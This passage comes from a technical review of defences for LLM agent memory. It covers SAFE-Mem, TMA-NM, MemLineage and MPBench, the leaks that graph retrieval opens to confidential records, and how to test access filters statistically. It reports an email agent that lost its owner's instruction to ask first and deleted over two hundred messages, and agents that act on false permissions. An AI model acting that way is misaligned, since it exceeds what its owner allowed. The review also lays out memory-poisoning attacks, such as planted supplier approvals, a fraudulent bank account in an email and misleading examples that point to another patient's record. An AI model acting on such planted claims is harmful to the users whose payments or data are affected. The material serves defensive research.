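When Petra asks something later, a model reads only her question *q*. It decides which kind of claim an answer needs, $u(q)$, and whom the question concerns, $t(q)$. With $s(m)$ as the scope of an entry *m*, the admission rule is

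$$\mathrm{use}(m,q) = 1 \iff \lambda(m) \ge u(q) \;\wedge\; \big(u(q) = \text{description} \;\vee\; t(q) \in s(m)\big)$$

To answer "What did that page say about suppliers?", the agent needs only a description. Both claims from the page qualify, so the agent can report that the page ranks Orrin first and claims that Tarn has approved it. To answer "Which supplier should we order seals from?", the agent needs a preference that holds for Petra. The warranty rule qualifies because a rule is stronger than a preference. The claimed approval doesn't qualify, so the model never receives it, and the agent has to choose by warranty or say that it doesn't know. In *SAFE-Mem*'s version of this case, a page claims that a team has approved a password manager.

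As in pre-filtering, the program applies the admission rule before it ranks the claims, so the false approval can't take one of the four places for claims in the model's context.

The admission rule doesn't keep memories confidential, though. A request for a description has no scope condition, so if Tarn used this rule alone, Ines could ask what HR's note said and learn about Dana Ruiz's medical leave. To prevent this, Tarn would have to require both $\mathrm{read}(p,m) = 1$ and $\mathrm{use}(m,q) = 1$.

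### The second check, before the agent acts

*SAFE-Mem* checks again when the agent calls a tool. Every claim in the context carries a marker with its effective level, which the program writes outside the claim's text. If the call contains an identifier, such as an account number, that isn't in the user's request, the program searches the context's entries for it. It refuses the call if the identifier appears only in entries below the level the request needs. For this check, that level is always at least "attribute", even if the question needed only a description.

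This protects Petra from M6, the email with a new bank account in the name of Kessler Tools. The email came from outside, so it is a description, and the program refuses a payment to the account number in it. But the program would also refuse the number on a genuine Kessler invoice, which comes from outside too, unless Petra typed it herself or had told the agent to keep it. For a finance department, this could mean a lot of confirmations.

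The check also allows identifiers that appear nowhere in the context. If the model miscopies an account number, the program finds no entry to compare it with and lets the call through.

### Which mistakes still matter

The model that assigns kinds will sometimes be wrong, but its errors can't give an outside source more authority. The channel alone sets $\alpha$, so the minimum for the Orrin claim is still description whether the model labels it a permission, a rule or a preference, and however many copies there are.

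Labeling a memory as the wrong kind can matter when its authority is high. If Petra mentions that Jonas likes Orrin Seals, the model should label the claim as a description of what Jonas likes. If the model labels it as Petra's preference instead, nothing lowers its authority, because the words came from her. If the model makes the opposite mistake and labels her warranty rule as a description, the agent ignores the rule when choosing a supplier.

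Mistakes in the channel records are more serious because *SAFE-Mem* assumes they are correct. If Petra pastes the web page into her message instead of attaching it, the program has to distinguish the pasted text from what she typed. Otherwise, the supplier's words get her full authority.

The model can also misclassify the use a request calls for. If it classifies "Which supplier should we order from?" as needing only a description, the false approval enters the context, though it is still marked as a description. The researchers compared the model's classifications with their own labels for 150 requests. GPT-5.6-terra matched their labels on whether a request needs a description or something stronger in 94.0% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did in 85.3%. Agreement on the exact kind of use was lower, at 84.7% and 68.7%.

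The choice of model matters a lot for some questions. Among test questions from attacks that tried to obtain passwords and other credentials, GPT-4o-mini classified 44.1% as needing only a description, while GPT-5.6-terra classified none that way.

Finally, users can endorse the wrong thing. If the agent suggests remembering the page's recommendation and Petra agrees, the recommendation counts as hers, but only for the kinds of use she agreed to. The model also has to recognize when a user is asking it to remember something. If Petra writes "keep the settings in this document", it has to decide which of the document's claims she means.

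The model's judgement of whether and how a sentence asks for something to be kept agreed with human labels in 84.0% of cases. *SAFE-Mem* gives the sample as 100 sentences but describes only four disagreements, which would match that rate if the sample were 25. One of the four errors kept something the user hadn't asked to keep, which is the dangerous kind of error. In a separate test, the researchers combined all 249 genuine requests to remember something with material from an attack. The system raised the user's own claim in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, and never raised the planted one.

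### Guarding only the actions

Other designs let the agent read and report untrusted memories freely and intervene only when it is about to take an action with consequences. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes one such design, TMA-NM. It also assigns each entry's authority when the agent writes it, based on the channel the content came through. Content from users and trusted tools may justify actions, the agent's own notes may only inform, and untrusted content may not justify anything. A summary of untrusted content stays untrusted, and so does the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

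Before a payment, the program checks whether the recipient comes from an untrusted entry. If so, it allows the payment only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the recipient or the user approves this exact payment. Each approval works once, for a specific tool, recipient and amount. For the account number in M6, confirmation from Tarn's supplier register and Kessler's bank would be enough. Two services that get their data from the same provider count as one source.

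Louck tested this with eight models. Without a defence, the agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and in 68% of attacks where the content had first gained apparent trust, for example through the agent's own summary. With TMA-NM, none of 192 attempts succeeded in any of the four types of attack. The system also allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed.

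Without such confirmation, it allowed legitimate actions based on untrusted content only if the user approved them. The 100% success rate for legitimate actions therefore depends on a second trusted source being available, and Louck does not say how often one is available in practice. When he removed the two-source rule, task success fell from 96% to 77%.

He also had a program search all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system, with three memory slots and up to two sessions. It found no state in which untrusted content led to an action without confirmation or approval. The model assumes that the channel labels are correct, as *SAFE-Mem* does. In tests where an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded.

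Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, track how entries derive from one another. Writers sign their entries cryptographically, and the system records which earlier entries were in the context and how strongly each one influenced the new entry. If risk runs from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), then an entry *c* gets

$$\mathrm{risk}(c) = \max_{p \,:\, w(p,c) > \tau} \mathrm{risk}(p)$$

Here *p* is an earlier entry, $w(p,c)$ is its estimated influence, between 0 and 1, and τ is a threshold. A gate blocks payments and other sensitive actions that rely on risky entries, but the agent may still use those entries in ordinary answers.

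If no earlier entry exceeds the threshold, the new entry counts as trusted. This is a fail-open default, and long chains of summaries can trigger it. Suppose a model estimates the influence of a web page on the first summary at 0.9, and each later link in the chain is 30% weaker than the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary loses its connection to the page, and the agent may act on that summary. Raising the threshold makes this worse. Giving every entry in the context a weight of 1 avoids the problem, but then even an entry with no real influence passes its risk to the new entry.

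Ouyang and Hou also offer a strict setting that refuses sensitive actions if they rely on memory entries without a recorded parent. In their tests, this blocked one of four harmless tasks, a reminder that the user had stored directly. For payments, I expect most companies would accept having some harmless requests blocked.

The evidence for MemLineage is thinner than Louck's. MemLineage blocked all three attacks in a fixed simulation with one run per attack. A second test used six banking cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. When the agent was set up to trust tool output, the attack succeeded in all six cases without a defence and in none with the gate. With the agent's normal setup, the attack succeeded in only one case even without a defence.

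In the banking cases, if an attacker supplied the recipient but a trusted bill contains the right one, the gate can replace the recipient and let the payment continue instead of refusing the task. With this method, the agent completed five of the six tasks in the normal setup, compared with two without a defence.

### Results on MPBench

*SAFE-Mem* compares these designs on MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues (2026) that pairs users' requests with web pages, emails, documents and tool output. In 3,241 cases, the material is designed to plant something in the agent's memory, such as a preference, a policy or a reason to trust someone. Another 2,999 cases are harmless. The researchers put all of them into one user's memory and later asked questions whose answers the attacks were meant to influence.

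An attack succeeds if the answer endorses the planted claim or acts on it, but not if it only reports what the source said. Recall is the share of the 249 explicit requests to remember something for which the agent later gives the right content. Restraint is the share of 2,607 harmless cases in which the agent doesn't state a suggestion about the user as a fact. In these cases, the material only suggests something about the user. The table gives percentages for two of the four models, GPT-5.6-terra before the slash and GPT-4o-mini after it.

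| Defence | Attack success | Recall | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 / 49.8 | 75.9 / 79.5 | 35.1 / 36.5 |
| A-MemGuard (compares memories with each other) | 13.1 / 41.0 | 70.3 / 73.5 | 42.1 / 37.3 |
| MemLineage | 24.6 / 45.4 | 72.3 / 81.1 | 35.3 / 37.1 |
| TMA-NM | 2.7 / 2.4 | 9.6 / 9.6 | 94.7 / 94.7 |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6 / 6.2 | 86.3 / 85.9 | 48.4 / 50.6 |

*SAFE-Mem* cut the attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.6% with the stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, and from 49.8% to 6.2% with the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini. It also answered more of the requests to remember something than the agent without a defence. TMA-NM blocked about as many attacks with GPT-5.6-terra and more with GPT-4o-mini, but answered only about 24 of the 249 requests. Users often make these requests in a message that also contains a document or page. TMA-NM then withholds the whole entry because part of it comes from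 an untrusted source, while *SAFE-Mem* extracts the request from the user's own sentences.

The comparison disadvantages TMA-NM and MemLineage because they guard actions, while MPBench scores answers. Louck excludes biased answers from his guarantee. To make TMA-NM affect answers, the *SAFE-Mem* researchers withheld every entry that came from outside, which is much stricter than Louck's rule for payments. The recall of 9.6% on MPBench and the 100% of legitimate actions in Louck's own tests therefore measure different things. The researchers also tried a version that withheld only security-relevant values. With a third model, Qwen3.8-Flash, that version had a recall of 76.3%, but attacks succeeded 35.3% of the time, not far below the 41.1% without a defence.

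*SAFE-Mem* reports weaker results on restraint. In about half of the harmless cases, the agent still stated a suggestion as a fact about the user.

The agent stored the planted claims in 38.0% of attacks with GPT-5.6-terra and 57.6% with GPT-4o-mini, but they reached the context for the later question in only 1.1% and 2.8%. Withholding the claims worked better than labelling them. When the researchers let inadmissible claims into the context with a marker that limited them to descriptions, attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini. The weaker model was more likely to fail to follow the marker.

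The researchers also rewrote the attacks to exploit knowledge of the design. Attack success rose by at most 1.4 percentage points with *SAFE-Mem*, compared with up to 20 points without a defence. Repetition hurt A-MemGuard much more, because many copies of a false claim can look like agreement. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks on A-MemGuard succeeded 36.0% of the time with three copies and 68.1% with five.

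GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded. It agreed with human labels on 167 of 200 answers. In 27 of the 33 disagreements, it counted a success where the human didn't, so the reported attack success rates are probably somewhat too high.

The tags reduce accuracy somewhat when nobody is attacking. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, *SAFE-Mem* answered 61.3% correctly with GPT-5.6-terra, compared with 64.9% with the same storage but no admission rule. The ordinary memory scored 50.2%, and *SAFE-Mem*'s gain over it came from the way it stores and finds text. On MPBench, the whole system needed 18% to 20% more model calls than the ordinary memory.

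### Patient records shared by several users

When several people share a memory, a legitimate user can plant misleading entries in it. *SAFE-Mem* tests this with EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about patient records by writing and running code. In the test, one user had planted misleading examples so that a colleague's question about one patient would lead the agent to another patient's record.

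| Defence | Wrote code for the wrong patient (%) | Ran code for the wrong patient (%) | Useful memories removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 69.0 | 0.0 |
| SAFE-Mem | 72.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| SAFE-Mem without the scope check | 42.9 | 44.4 | 2.0 |
| TMA-NM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |
| A separate memory for each user | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 |

With *SAFE-Mem*, the agent wrote code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but none of that code ran. The wrong patient's number appeared only in entries whose authority covered another user, so the check at the tool call blocked the code. Without the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks ran. TMA-NM and separate memories were just as safe, but they removed about 70% of the memories that would have helped with ordinary questions.

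*SAFE-Mem* doesn't give the number of questions, but the percentages fit totals of 27 to 30. For example, 72.4% is 21 of 29 and 44.4% is 12 of 27. The difference between 12 failures and 0 is large enough to suggest that the scope check works, but smaller differences in the table mean little. As with the 50 chains in the MemClaw test, zero failures in so few cases don't establish that the failure rate is near zero.

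Refusing a doctor's query about a patient is safer than returning another patient's data, but the doctor still has to find the answer elsewhere.

### False permissions without an attacker

An agent can also create false permissions by itself. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites a February 2026 case in which an email agent condensed its context and lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting. The agent then deleted more than two hundred messages it was only supposed to review.

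To measure such errors, they wrote histories from procurement, cybersecurity and finance in which people grant, change and withdraw permissions. One model turns each history into a memory, and a second acts on the memory without seeing the history. In one case, a buyer may order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. An amendment limits the permission to lunches, but a later record in the company's accounting software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model adds refreshments to the permission, and the second orders them.

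When the model that wrote the memory saw the whole history at once and produced structured records, the model that carried out requests took 0.8% of the unauthorized actions users requested. The rate was 27.7% when the first model updated its records step by step, as a long-running agent does. When the memory contained a false permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Replacing the faulty memory with a correct one prevented all but 1 of 390 unauthorized actions. Using a different model to carry out the requests made almost no difference, so a company has to correct the memory itself.

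Cerruti and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Unauthorized actions taken, before and after (%) | Legitimate actions taken, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only records whose sources may all grant permissions | 23.5 → 7.3 | 93.1 → 53.2 |
| Let the model extract changes and a fixed program apply them | 23.4 → 9.3 | 93.0 → 68.6 |
| Tell the model to record only permissions from authorized people | 27.7 → 13.5 | 94.5 → 92.2 |
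| Rebuild the memory from the full history at every third step | 27.7 → 4.3 | 94.5 → 96.0 |

The first two rows pool all cases, while the last two average the three fields, so their starting values differ.

The source filter in the first row is closest to an authority tag on a whole entry. It prevented most unauthorized actions but also nearly half of the legitimate ones, because it deleted valid permissions that cited both a colleague and the person who granted them. TMA-NM's low recall on MPBench showed the same weakness. A company that uses authority tags should therefore attach them to individual statements where it can.

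Even after this filtering, memory contained false permissions for 5.4% of the unauthorized requests. The right person had granted permission, but the record stated the wrong limits or left out a withdrawal. Tags based only on the source would not detect these errors.

Rebuilding gave the best average results, but the model that writes the memory had to process 1.2 to 3 times as much input text. Timing also mattered. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading record, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The instruction in the third row helped in procurement and finance but raised the rate in cybersecurity from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the model produced malformed updates more often and old permissions stayed in force.

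Feeding a log of the agent's decisions back into its memory also caused problems. The models created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 when the added lines were neutral. The main harm was to legitimate work, which fell by 14.3 percentage points relative to the neutral lines after three rounds.

*SAFE-Mem*'s channel rule would probably stop the caterer mistake, since the accounting record comes from a document or tool and could only count as a description. Withdrawn permissions are harder to handle. Suppose Petra allows the agent to pay Kessler up to 50,000 euros and a month later tells it to ask her first. Both statements come from Petra, so they can have equal authority. If the search returns both and the system recognizes the contradiction, it marks both as contested and the agent reports the disagreement. But the system compares only the claims that the search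 returns, so if the newer instruction isn't among them, the old permission still looks valid.

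## Retrieval that follows links between memories

A similarity search finds entries that resemble the question. If the answer is spread over two entries and only one resembles the question, the search can miss the other. As *post-graph-rag* explains, the second entry often looks relevant only to someone who has already read the first, so ranking the results more carefully doesn't help.

Many memory systems therefore also store a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. In *ReMindRAG* (2025), some nodes are passages of text and others are entities, such as the people, systems and projects that the passages mention. Each entity links to the passages that mention it and to related entities. Retrieval starts at the nodes that best match the question and follows the links from there. Two documents that mention the same person are two steps apart, even if they have nothing else in common.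 *SAFE-Mem* also uses shared entity nodes to connect claims from different documents.

### From a permitted note to a medical record

Suppose Tarn's memory gets a ninth entry, M9: "Dana Ruiz wrote the checklist for the controller release." It has sensitivity 1, and only engineering may read it. Ines asks who wrote the checklist.

1. The search applies the read rule and passes on its best hit, M9.
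2. The program recognizes two names in M9, "Dana Ruiz" and "controller", and goes to their entity nodes.
3. From there, it follows the links to every other entry that contains either name. "Dana Ruiz" leads to M3 and M7, and "controller" leads to M1, M2 and M8.
4. It puts all six entries into the model's context.

Ines is allowed to read M9, M1 and M2, and the failed test in M2 may be useful to her. But the context now also contains her colleague's medical leave and Osprey's schedule, each two links away from a note she is allowed to read. The search filter worked and every tag is correct. The leak occurs because the program doesn't apply the read rule again in step 3.

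*post-graph-rag* warns about this leak and restricts the links as well as the search. Each tenant can divide its data into "spaces", each with its own entity nodes. Tarn's "controller" and Osprey's "controller" are then separate nodes, so no path leads from M9 to M8. Inside one space, though, engineering and HR would share the node for Dana Ruiz. To separate them, Tarn would need a space for each role and, as with separate indexes, extra copies of shared entries.

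### How often ordinary questions leak

Scott Thornton measured how often link-following crosses such boundaries. His measure, Retrieval Pivot Risk, is the share of a user's queries that bring at least one unauthorized item into the context:

$$\mathrm{RPR}(u) = \Pr_q\big[\,\exists\, x \in S(q) : L(x) > C(u) \;\vee\; T(x) \neq T(u)\,\big]$$

Here $S(q)$ is the set of items in the context for query *q*, and *L*, *C* and *T* are sensitivity, clearance and tenant, as in the read rule. Entity nodes belong to no tenant, and Thornton doesn't count them as leaks. The measure is the same whether a context contains one forbidden item or twenty, so he also reports the average number of forbidden items per query.

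He used his synthetic company archive, the Enron emails and the company filings. The archive has four tenants (engineering, finance, HR and security), and 40 names appear by design in several tenants' documents. The Enron departments share 19 names. The filings come from 20 companies grouped into four industries, which serve as the tenants and share 13 names, such as auditors and investors.

The simplest pipeline runs only a filtered similarity search, which returns ten passages. A second also follows links for two steps and collects up to 100 nodes without checking permissions again. A third adds a permission check for every node it reaches. Four more add other restrictions, such as a list of permitted link types or a lower limit on the number of nodes.

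| Collection | Queries that leaked without a second check | Unauthorized items per query | Items in context without the check | Items in context with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 95.4% | 16.0 | 110 | 56 |
| Enron | 69.5% | 7.1 | 45 | 25 |
| Company filings | 8.5% | 0.4 | 39 | 22 |

The filtered search alone leaked nothing in any collection, and neither did link-following with the check.

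The synthetic figure comes from 350 ordinary questions, such as requests to describe a system or summarize a supplier's contract, of which 334 (95.4%) caused leaks. Another 150 questions deliberately mentioned shared names or other departments' subjects, and 94.7% of them caused leaks, so trying to cross the boundary did not raise the rate. A stronger embedding model raised the rate for ordinary questions to 99.4%. Thornton attributes this to better search results mentioning more entities, which lead to more of the graph.

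When Thornton generated the documents without the 40 shared names, 93 of 100 boundary-crossing questions still leaked, though the average number of unauthorized items fell from 34.5 to 21.5. His name-recognition software also turned dates, sums of money and general terms into entities. In 52% of the ordinary queries that leaked, the path contained none of the 40 names. At Tarn, a node for "March" could connect the release date in M1 with Osprey's schedule in M8. Removing shared suppliers and employees from the graph would therefore not be enough to prevent leaks.

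Leakage rose sharply with the limit on expansion, from no queries at 25 nodes to about 66% at 50 and about 93% at 100. A low limit probably works because the names in the ten search results use up all the places before the program reaches the second step. But this isn't dependable protection. M9 contains only two names, so a limit of 25 would leave plenty of room for M3.

Limiting the expansion to one step also stopped the leaks, but this depends on where the program starts counting. Thornton's results fit a count that starts at the passage, which puts the entity one step away and the forbidden passage, M3, two steps away. His formal definition starts at the entity, which puts M3 one step away and therefore within the limit.

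Thornton plausibly attributes the differences between the collections to how densely shared names connect the tenants. But removing the 40 names barely changed how many synthetic queries leaked, so the number of shared names can't be the whole explanation. The Enron and company contexts were also much smaller, so they had less room for forbidden items.

Thornton describes the Enron result, 139 of 200, as a rate for ordinary questions, but 100 of the 200 questions in his test set were designed to cross departments. Also, most of the emails are tagged PUBLIC, so many of the "unauthorized" items may have been routine mail from another department.

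Only some of what is in the context reaches the user. Thornton scored several models' answers for names from the leaked material, and the scores ranged from 0.025 for DeepSeek-V3 on the company filings to 0.321 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic documents. The equivalent score for leaked facts never exceeded 0.072.

### Which tag blocks the HR record

Thornton's second check applies the tenant and clearance conditions of the read rule to each node. Entity nodes, such as "Dana Ruiz", all fail this check because their tenant field is empty and so matches nobody's tenant.

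Thornton writes that this cuts the path at the entity, before the program can reach the forbidden passage. But in his implementation, the program first follows all the links and then applies the check to the finished list. By that time, it has already passed through "Dana Ruiz" and collected M3. For Ines, the check gives these results:

| Node | Tenant | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Ruiz, controller | none | none | removed, no matching tenant |
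| M3, M7 | Tarn | 3 | removed, above her clearance of 2 |
| M8 | Osprey | 1 | removed, wrong tenant |
| M1, M2 | Tarn | 1 and 2 | kept |

Removing "Dana Ruiz" from the list has no effect on M3. M3's own sensitivity tag of 3 blocks it. If someone in HR had filed the note with sensitivity 1, the check would still remove the entity node, but Ines would get the note.

Thornton's figures support this reading. With the check, the average context had 56 items. The search supplied ten of these, and the other 46 came from following links. Some of the 46 may have been neighbouring passages from the same documents, but a document had only about two passages on average, so that would explain roughly ten. Most of the rest must have come through entity nodes, which would be impossible if the check had blocked paths through those nodes.

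The difference is easy to miss. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as enforcing authorization "at each graph-traversal hop". Thornton also calls it per-hop authorization, but says that the filter runs after the expansion.

The check uses the same tags as the leakage measure and removes every item that the measure would count as unauthorized. The result of zero leaks is therefore guaranteed if the program applies the check to the whole list. The experiment shows that a check at this point catches items the first filter can't, but it provides no evidence that the tags are right.

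The same applies to the tests with planted documents. In four types of attack, with ten queries each, every query leaked without the second check and none leaked with it. Three further attacks on the defences themselves had the same outcome. Thornton also measured no leakage when he mislabeled up to 5% of the sensitivity tags at random, and he attributes this to the intact tenant tags.

### What disappears along with the leaks

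Without the check, an average context from the synthetic collection had 16 unauthorized items and 94 others. The check kept 56 of those 94. Thornton attributes the loss entirely to the removal of entity nodes, which his check treats as forbidden even though his leakage measure counts them as harmless.

An entity node enters the context as a name, a type and up to three relations, such as "depends on CloudCorp". The names often appear in the passages anyway, so losing them may not matter much. But a relation can come from a passage that isn't in the context, and such connections are a main reason to build a graph. Thornton couldn't test how much these losses hurt the answers, because his synthetic documents aren't labeled for relevance. With the check, the context still has 5.6 times as many items as the search alone provides, but nobody knows whether the extra items improve the answers. The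 check adds little delay, since the median retrieval time was about 27 milliseconds with or without it.

Letting all entity nodes through would be unsafe. *Let's have a chat with the EU AI Act* (2025) describes an indexing method that merges the summaries for each entity into one block of text. At Tarn, the block for Dana Ruiz might read "Engineer, wrote the release checklist, on medical leave until 1 April." This is a derived memory, so under the inheritance rule, the audience would have to satisfy the tags of both M9 and M3. A single relation, "Dana Ruiz is on medical leave", reveals just as much. Thornton's measure would miss both, because it doesn't count entity nodes as leaks.

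Links can also reveal information without any text. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) warns that people may infer private information from patterns of relations. For example, a link between Dana Ruiz and a clinic would be enough to make Ines wonder whether Dana is a patient there.

Thornton suggests a finer rule, which he hasn't tested. The program would label each entity with all the tenants whose documents mention it. A user could see the entity and follow its links if their tenant was on that list, but the program would still check their access to each passage separately.

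This works well for the bare name, which Ines already knows from M9, but descriptions and relations need the tags of the entries they came from. Tarn would have to list roles as well as tenants, since its departments belong to the same tenant. It would also have to keep the lists up to date. If someone deletes the only engineering note that mentions a person, an outdated list would still show engineers that person's node.

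A program can also use links without fetching more text. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traces each entry back to its sources to calculate how far to trust it. It removes entries the agent isn't allowed to read before ranking the rest, and it doesn't add the sources it traces to the context. This avoids the path from M9 to M3, but it loses the main advantage of following links, which is finding entries that don't resemble the question. If none of a new entry's sources has a permission list, MAP-Graph lets every agent working on the task read the entry, the opposite of Thornton's default for missing permissions.

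### Filtering afterwards or stopping on the way

Thornton considers a version that stops at forbidden nodes instead of filtering the finished list. He expects it to be faster and equally secure. That holds if the tags are accurate, but the designs respond differently to a wrong tag. Suppose someone gives M3 sensitivity 1 and lists all three roles:

| Design | What Ines gets with correct tags | Effect of the wrong tag on M3 |
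|---|---|---|
| Follow every link, then filter | M9, M1, M2 | She also gets M3 |
| Stop at every node that fails, including untagged names | M9 | None |
| Pass through names that engineering documents mention, but check every entry | M9, M1, M2 | She also gets M3 |

The second design protects M3 even with the wrong tag, because the program stops before reaching it. But it also prevents Ines from finding M1 and M2, so following links achieves almost nothing. Thornton concedes that his check is equivalent to disabling travel through entities, a criticism that fits this design much better than the one he tested. The design also doesn't protect M3 from ordinary searches, which can still return the mistagged note if Ines asks about Dana directly.

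The third design gives the same results as the first in this small example, but in a larger graph it has two advantages if it also stops at forbidden entries. One is that it keeps forbidden nodes from taking up places under the 100-node limit. When the program filtered afterwards in the synthetic collection, these nodes took 16 places on average. With hundreds of tenants, they could take nearly all 100, as other tenants' passages took nearly all the places in the OGX search test.

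Longer paths can also make results depend on a connection that exists only in a forbidden record. The pipeline in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) normally expands two steps but uses four for one set of questions. Four steps from M9 could lead through "Dana Ruiz" to M3, then through a node for "1 April" to an engineering entry with the same date. A filter at the end would remove M3 but keep the engineering entry, which Ines is allowed to read, even though the search reached it through M3. Stopping the path at M3 prevents this.

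*ObjectGraph* (2026), a file format for agents, hides nodes outside an agent's role from the index, so the agent doesn't learn that they exist. The format also has the program automatically fetch any node that a selected node lists as a requirement. A developer would have to make sure these fetches also follow the role restrictions.

Some systems use links to rank results, so links can affect what an agent retrieves even when every retrieved entry is permitted. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, found that one writer's links can change which of another writer's genuine entries an agent reads. Checking the selected entries can't detect this, because nothing is wrong with any of them. Discarding every result within two steps of a distrusted link reduced the share of attacked queries that kept the correct entry from 50% to 17%, because the victim's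 own entries were also near those links.

They had more success with a rule that counts a writer's links only where those links touch the writer's own entries. In a memory of two-person conversations, this rule did not reduce recall, and it kept the correct entry as often as deleting the hostile links would have. The rule concerns who wrote a link, so it doesn't by itself stop a confidential record from affecting the ranking. To prevent that, the program would have to rank Ines's results using only links from entries she may read.

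## How to test a memory filter beyond small test sets

Tarn Pumps needs to test the filter before letting three departments share one memory. A bug or a wrong tag can let a forbidden entry reach Ines, and an answer can reveal a forbidden fact without quoting any entry. Finding all these failures takes three separate tests.

| Test | What the tester compares | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
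| Enforcement | The entries in the model's context with the entries the tags allow | Bugs, unfiltered search paths, outdated caches | Wrong tags |
| Tagging | The tags with the judgement of someone who knows the policy and hasn't seen the tags | Wrong and missing tags | Bugs in the filter |
| Disclosure | The agent's answer with a list of facts the person mustn't learn | Leaks through summaries, hints and inference | Forbidden entries that the model read but didn't mention |

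Many studies check only the answers. Liu objects that a model can give an acceptable answer even when its context contains a forbidden fact. In Thornton's tests of link-following, for example, only some of the unauthorized material in the contexts reached the answers.

### Scoring leaks with the filter's own tags

Suppose someone in HR mistakenly tags M3, the note on Dana Ruiz's medical leave, with sensitivity 1 and all three roles. The agent then writes M7 from M1 and M3, and M7 inherits the same tags. Ines, Petra and Jonas can now read both entries, so six of the 21 user-entry pairs that the filter should refuse are false permits, or 29%.

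A tester who uses the stored tags to determine the correct decisions gets a different result. The tags permit 17 of the 32 pairs and forbid 15. The filter's decisions match the tags in all 32 cases, so the tester reports no leaks.

This happens with any tagging error. Let $\mathrm{read}(p,m)$ be the correct decision and $\mathrm{read}'(p,m)$ the decision that follows from the stored tags. A filter without bugs releases an entry exactly when $\mathrm{read}'(p,m) = 1$, so

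$$P(\text{release} \mid \mathrm{read}' = 0) = 0, \qquad P(\text{release} \mid \mathrm{read} = 0) = P(\mathrm{read}' = 1 \mid \mathrm{read} = 0)$$

The left-hand rate is zero even if someone shuffles all the tags in the store at random. The right-hand rate is the false permit rate that Tarn cares about, and measuring it requires correct access decisions from a source other than the tags.

A tester can check for this mistake by loosening some tags and rerunning the test. If the leak rate stays at zero even though the filter releases more, the test is measuring leaks against the altered tags.

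The tags in Liu's large test are correct because the program that generated the conversations also recorded who took part in each one. This makes the test suitable for checking enforcement, but it does not show how often a real messaging service would link an account to the wrong person.

### How many clean queries are enough

A test without a leak doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero. If the real rate is *p* and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* queries is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

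$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean queries, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 10%. After 1,000, it is 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean queries.

Several of the studies discussed so far found no leaks, but their tests differ greatly in size:

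| Test | Trials without a leak | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Thornton, each type of attack with planted documents | 10 queries | 26% |
| *SAFE-Mem*, code run for the wrong patient | about 29 questions | 10% |
| Arceo and Narsing, requests for another tenant's documents | 300 probes | 1.0% |
| Budigi and Sirigiri, filtering in the database | 1,000 queries | 0.3% |
| Liu, two designs with permission checks | 10,000 histories | 0.03% |

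The 0.3% upper bound on the leak rate of Budigi and Sirigiri's database is higher than the 0.2% leak rate of the system they compared it with, so their 1,000 queries can't establish that the database leaks less.

One leak in 3,000 queries raises the upper bound on the leak rate to 0.16%. If a bug caused the leak, the tester has to fix it and restart the test, because the earlier queries tested a different program. A good filter can also fail a strict test by bad luck. A filter that leaks on average once in 5,000 queries has about a 45% chance of leaking at least once in a run of 3,000.

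The formula assumes independent queries, but test sets often contain many near-copies. A common correction for *n* queries in groups of *m* similar ones is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ measures how strongly the results within a group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose a tester writes 300 questions and makes ten versions of each by changing the names. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 queries count as about 545 independent queries, and the upper bound is 0.55% instead of 0.1%. To reach 0.1%, the tester would need about 16,500 queries of this kind. ρ can't be estimated from a test with no leaks, so the cautious choice is to count only the 300 original questions.

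*GateMem* has 727 access tests, but the 171 for offices come from only 17 simulated histories. GPT-5.4, with the whole history in its context, had a violation rate of 33.9% on the office tests. The 95% interval would be about 27% to 41% if the tests were independent, but about 24% to 44% if results from the same history had a correlation (ρ) of just 0.1.

Counting all 200,000 contexts in Liu's test instead of the 10,000 histories would give a bound of 0.0015%, which is too optimistic because each history supplied 20 contexts. One program also generated all the histories from eight themes, so even the 0.03% bound may not hold for real conversations.

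An upper bound applies only to the kinds of request in the test. If all 3,000 queries are similarity searches, the bound doesn't cover requests for an entry by number. In the MemClaw study by Margalit and colleagues, such requests skipped part of the permission check, and similarity searches would not have revealed this, however many were run. The tester should calculate a separate bound for each way of reading the memory.

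### Auditing the tags

Suppose a larger company has a million entries that everyone may read, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) should be restricted. A random audit of 1,000 entries finds one of these on average, and 37% of such audits find none. An auditor who finds none can only conclude that at most about 3,000 entries have this error.

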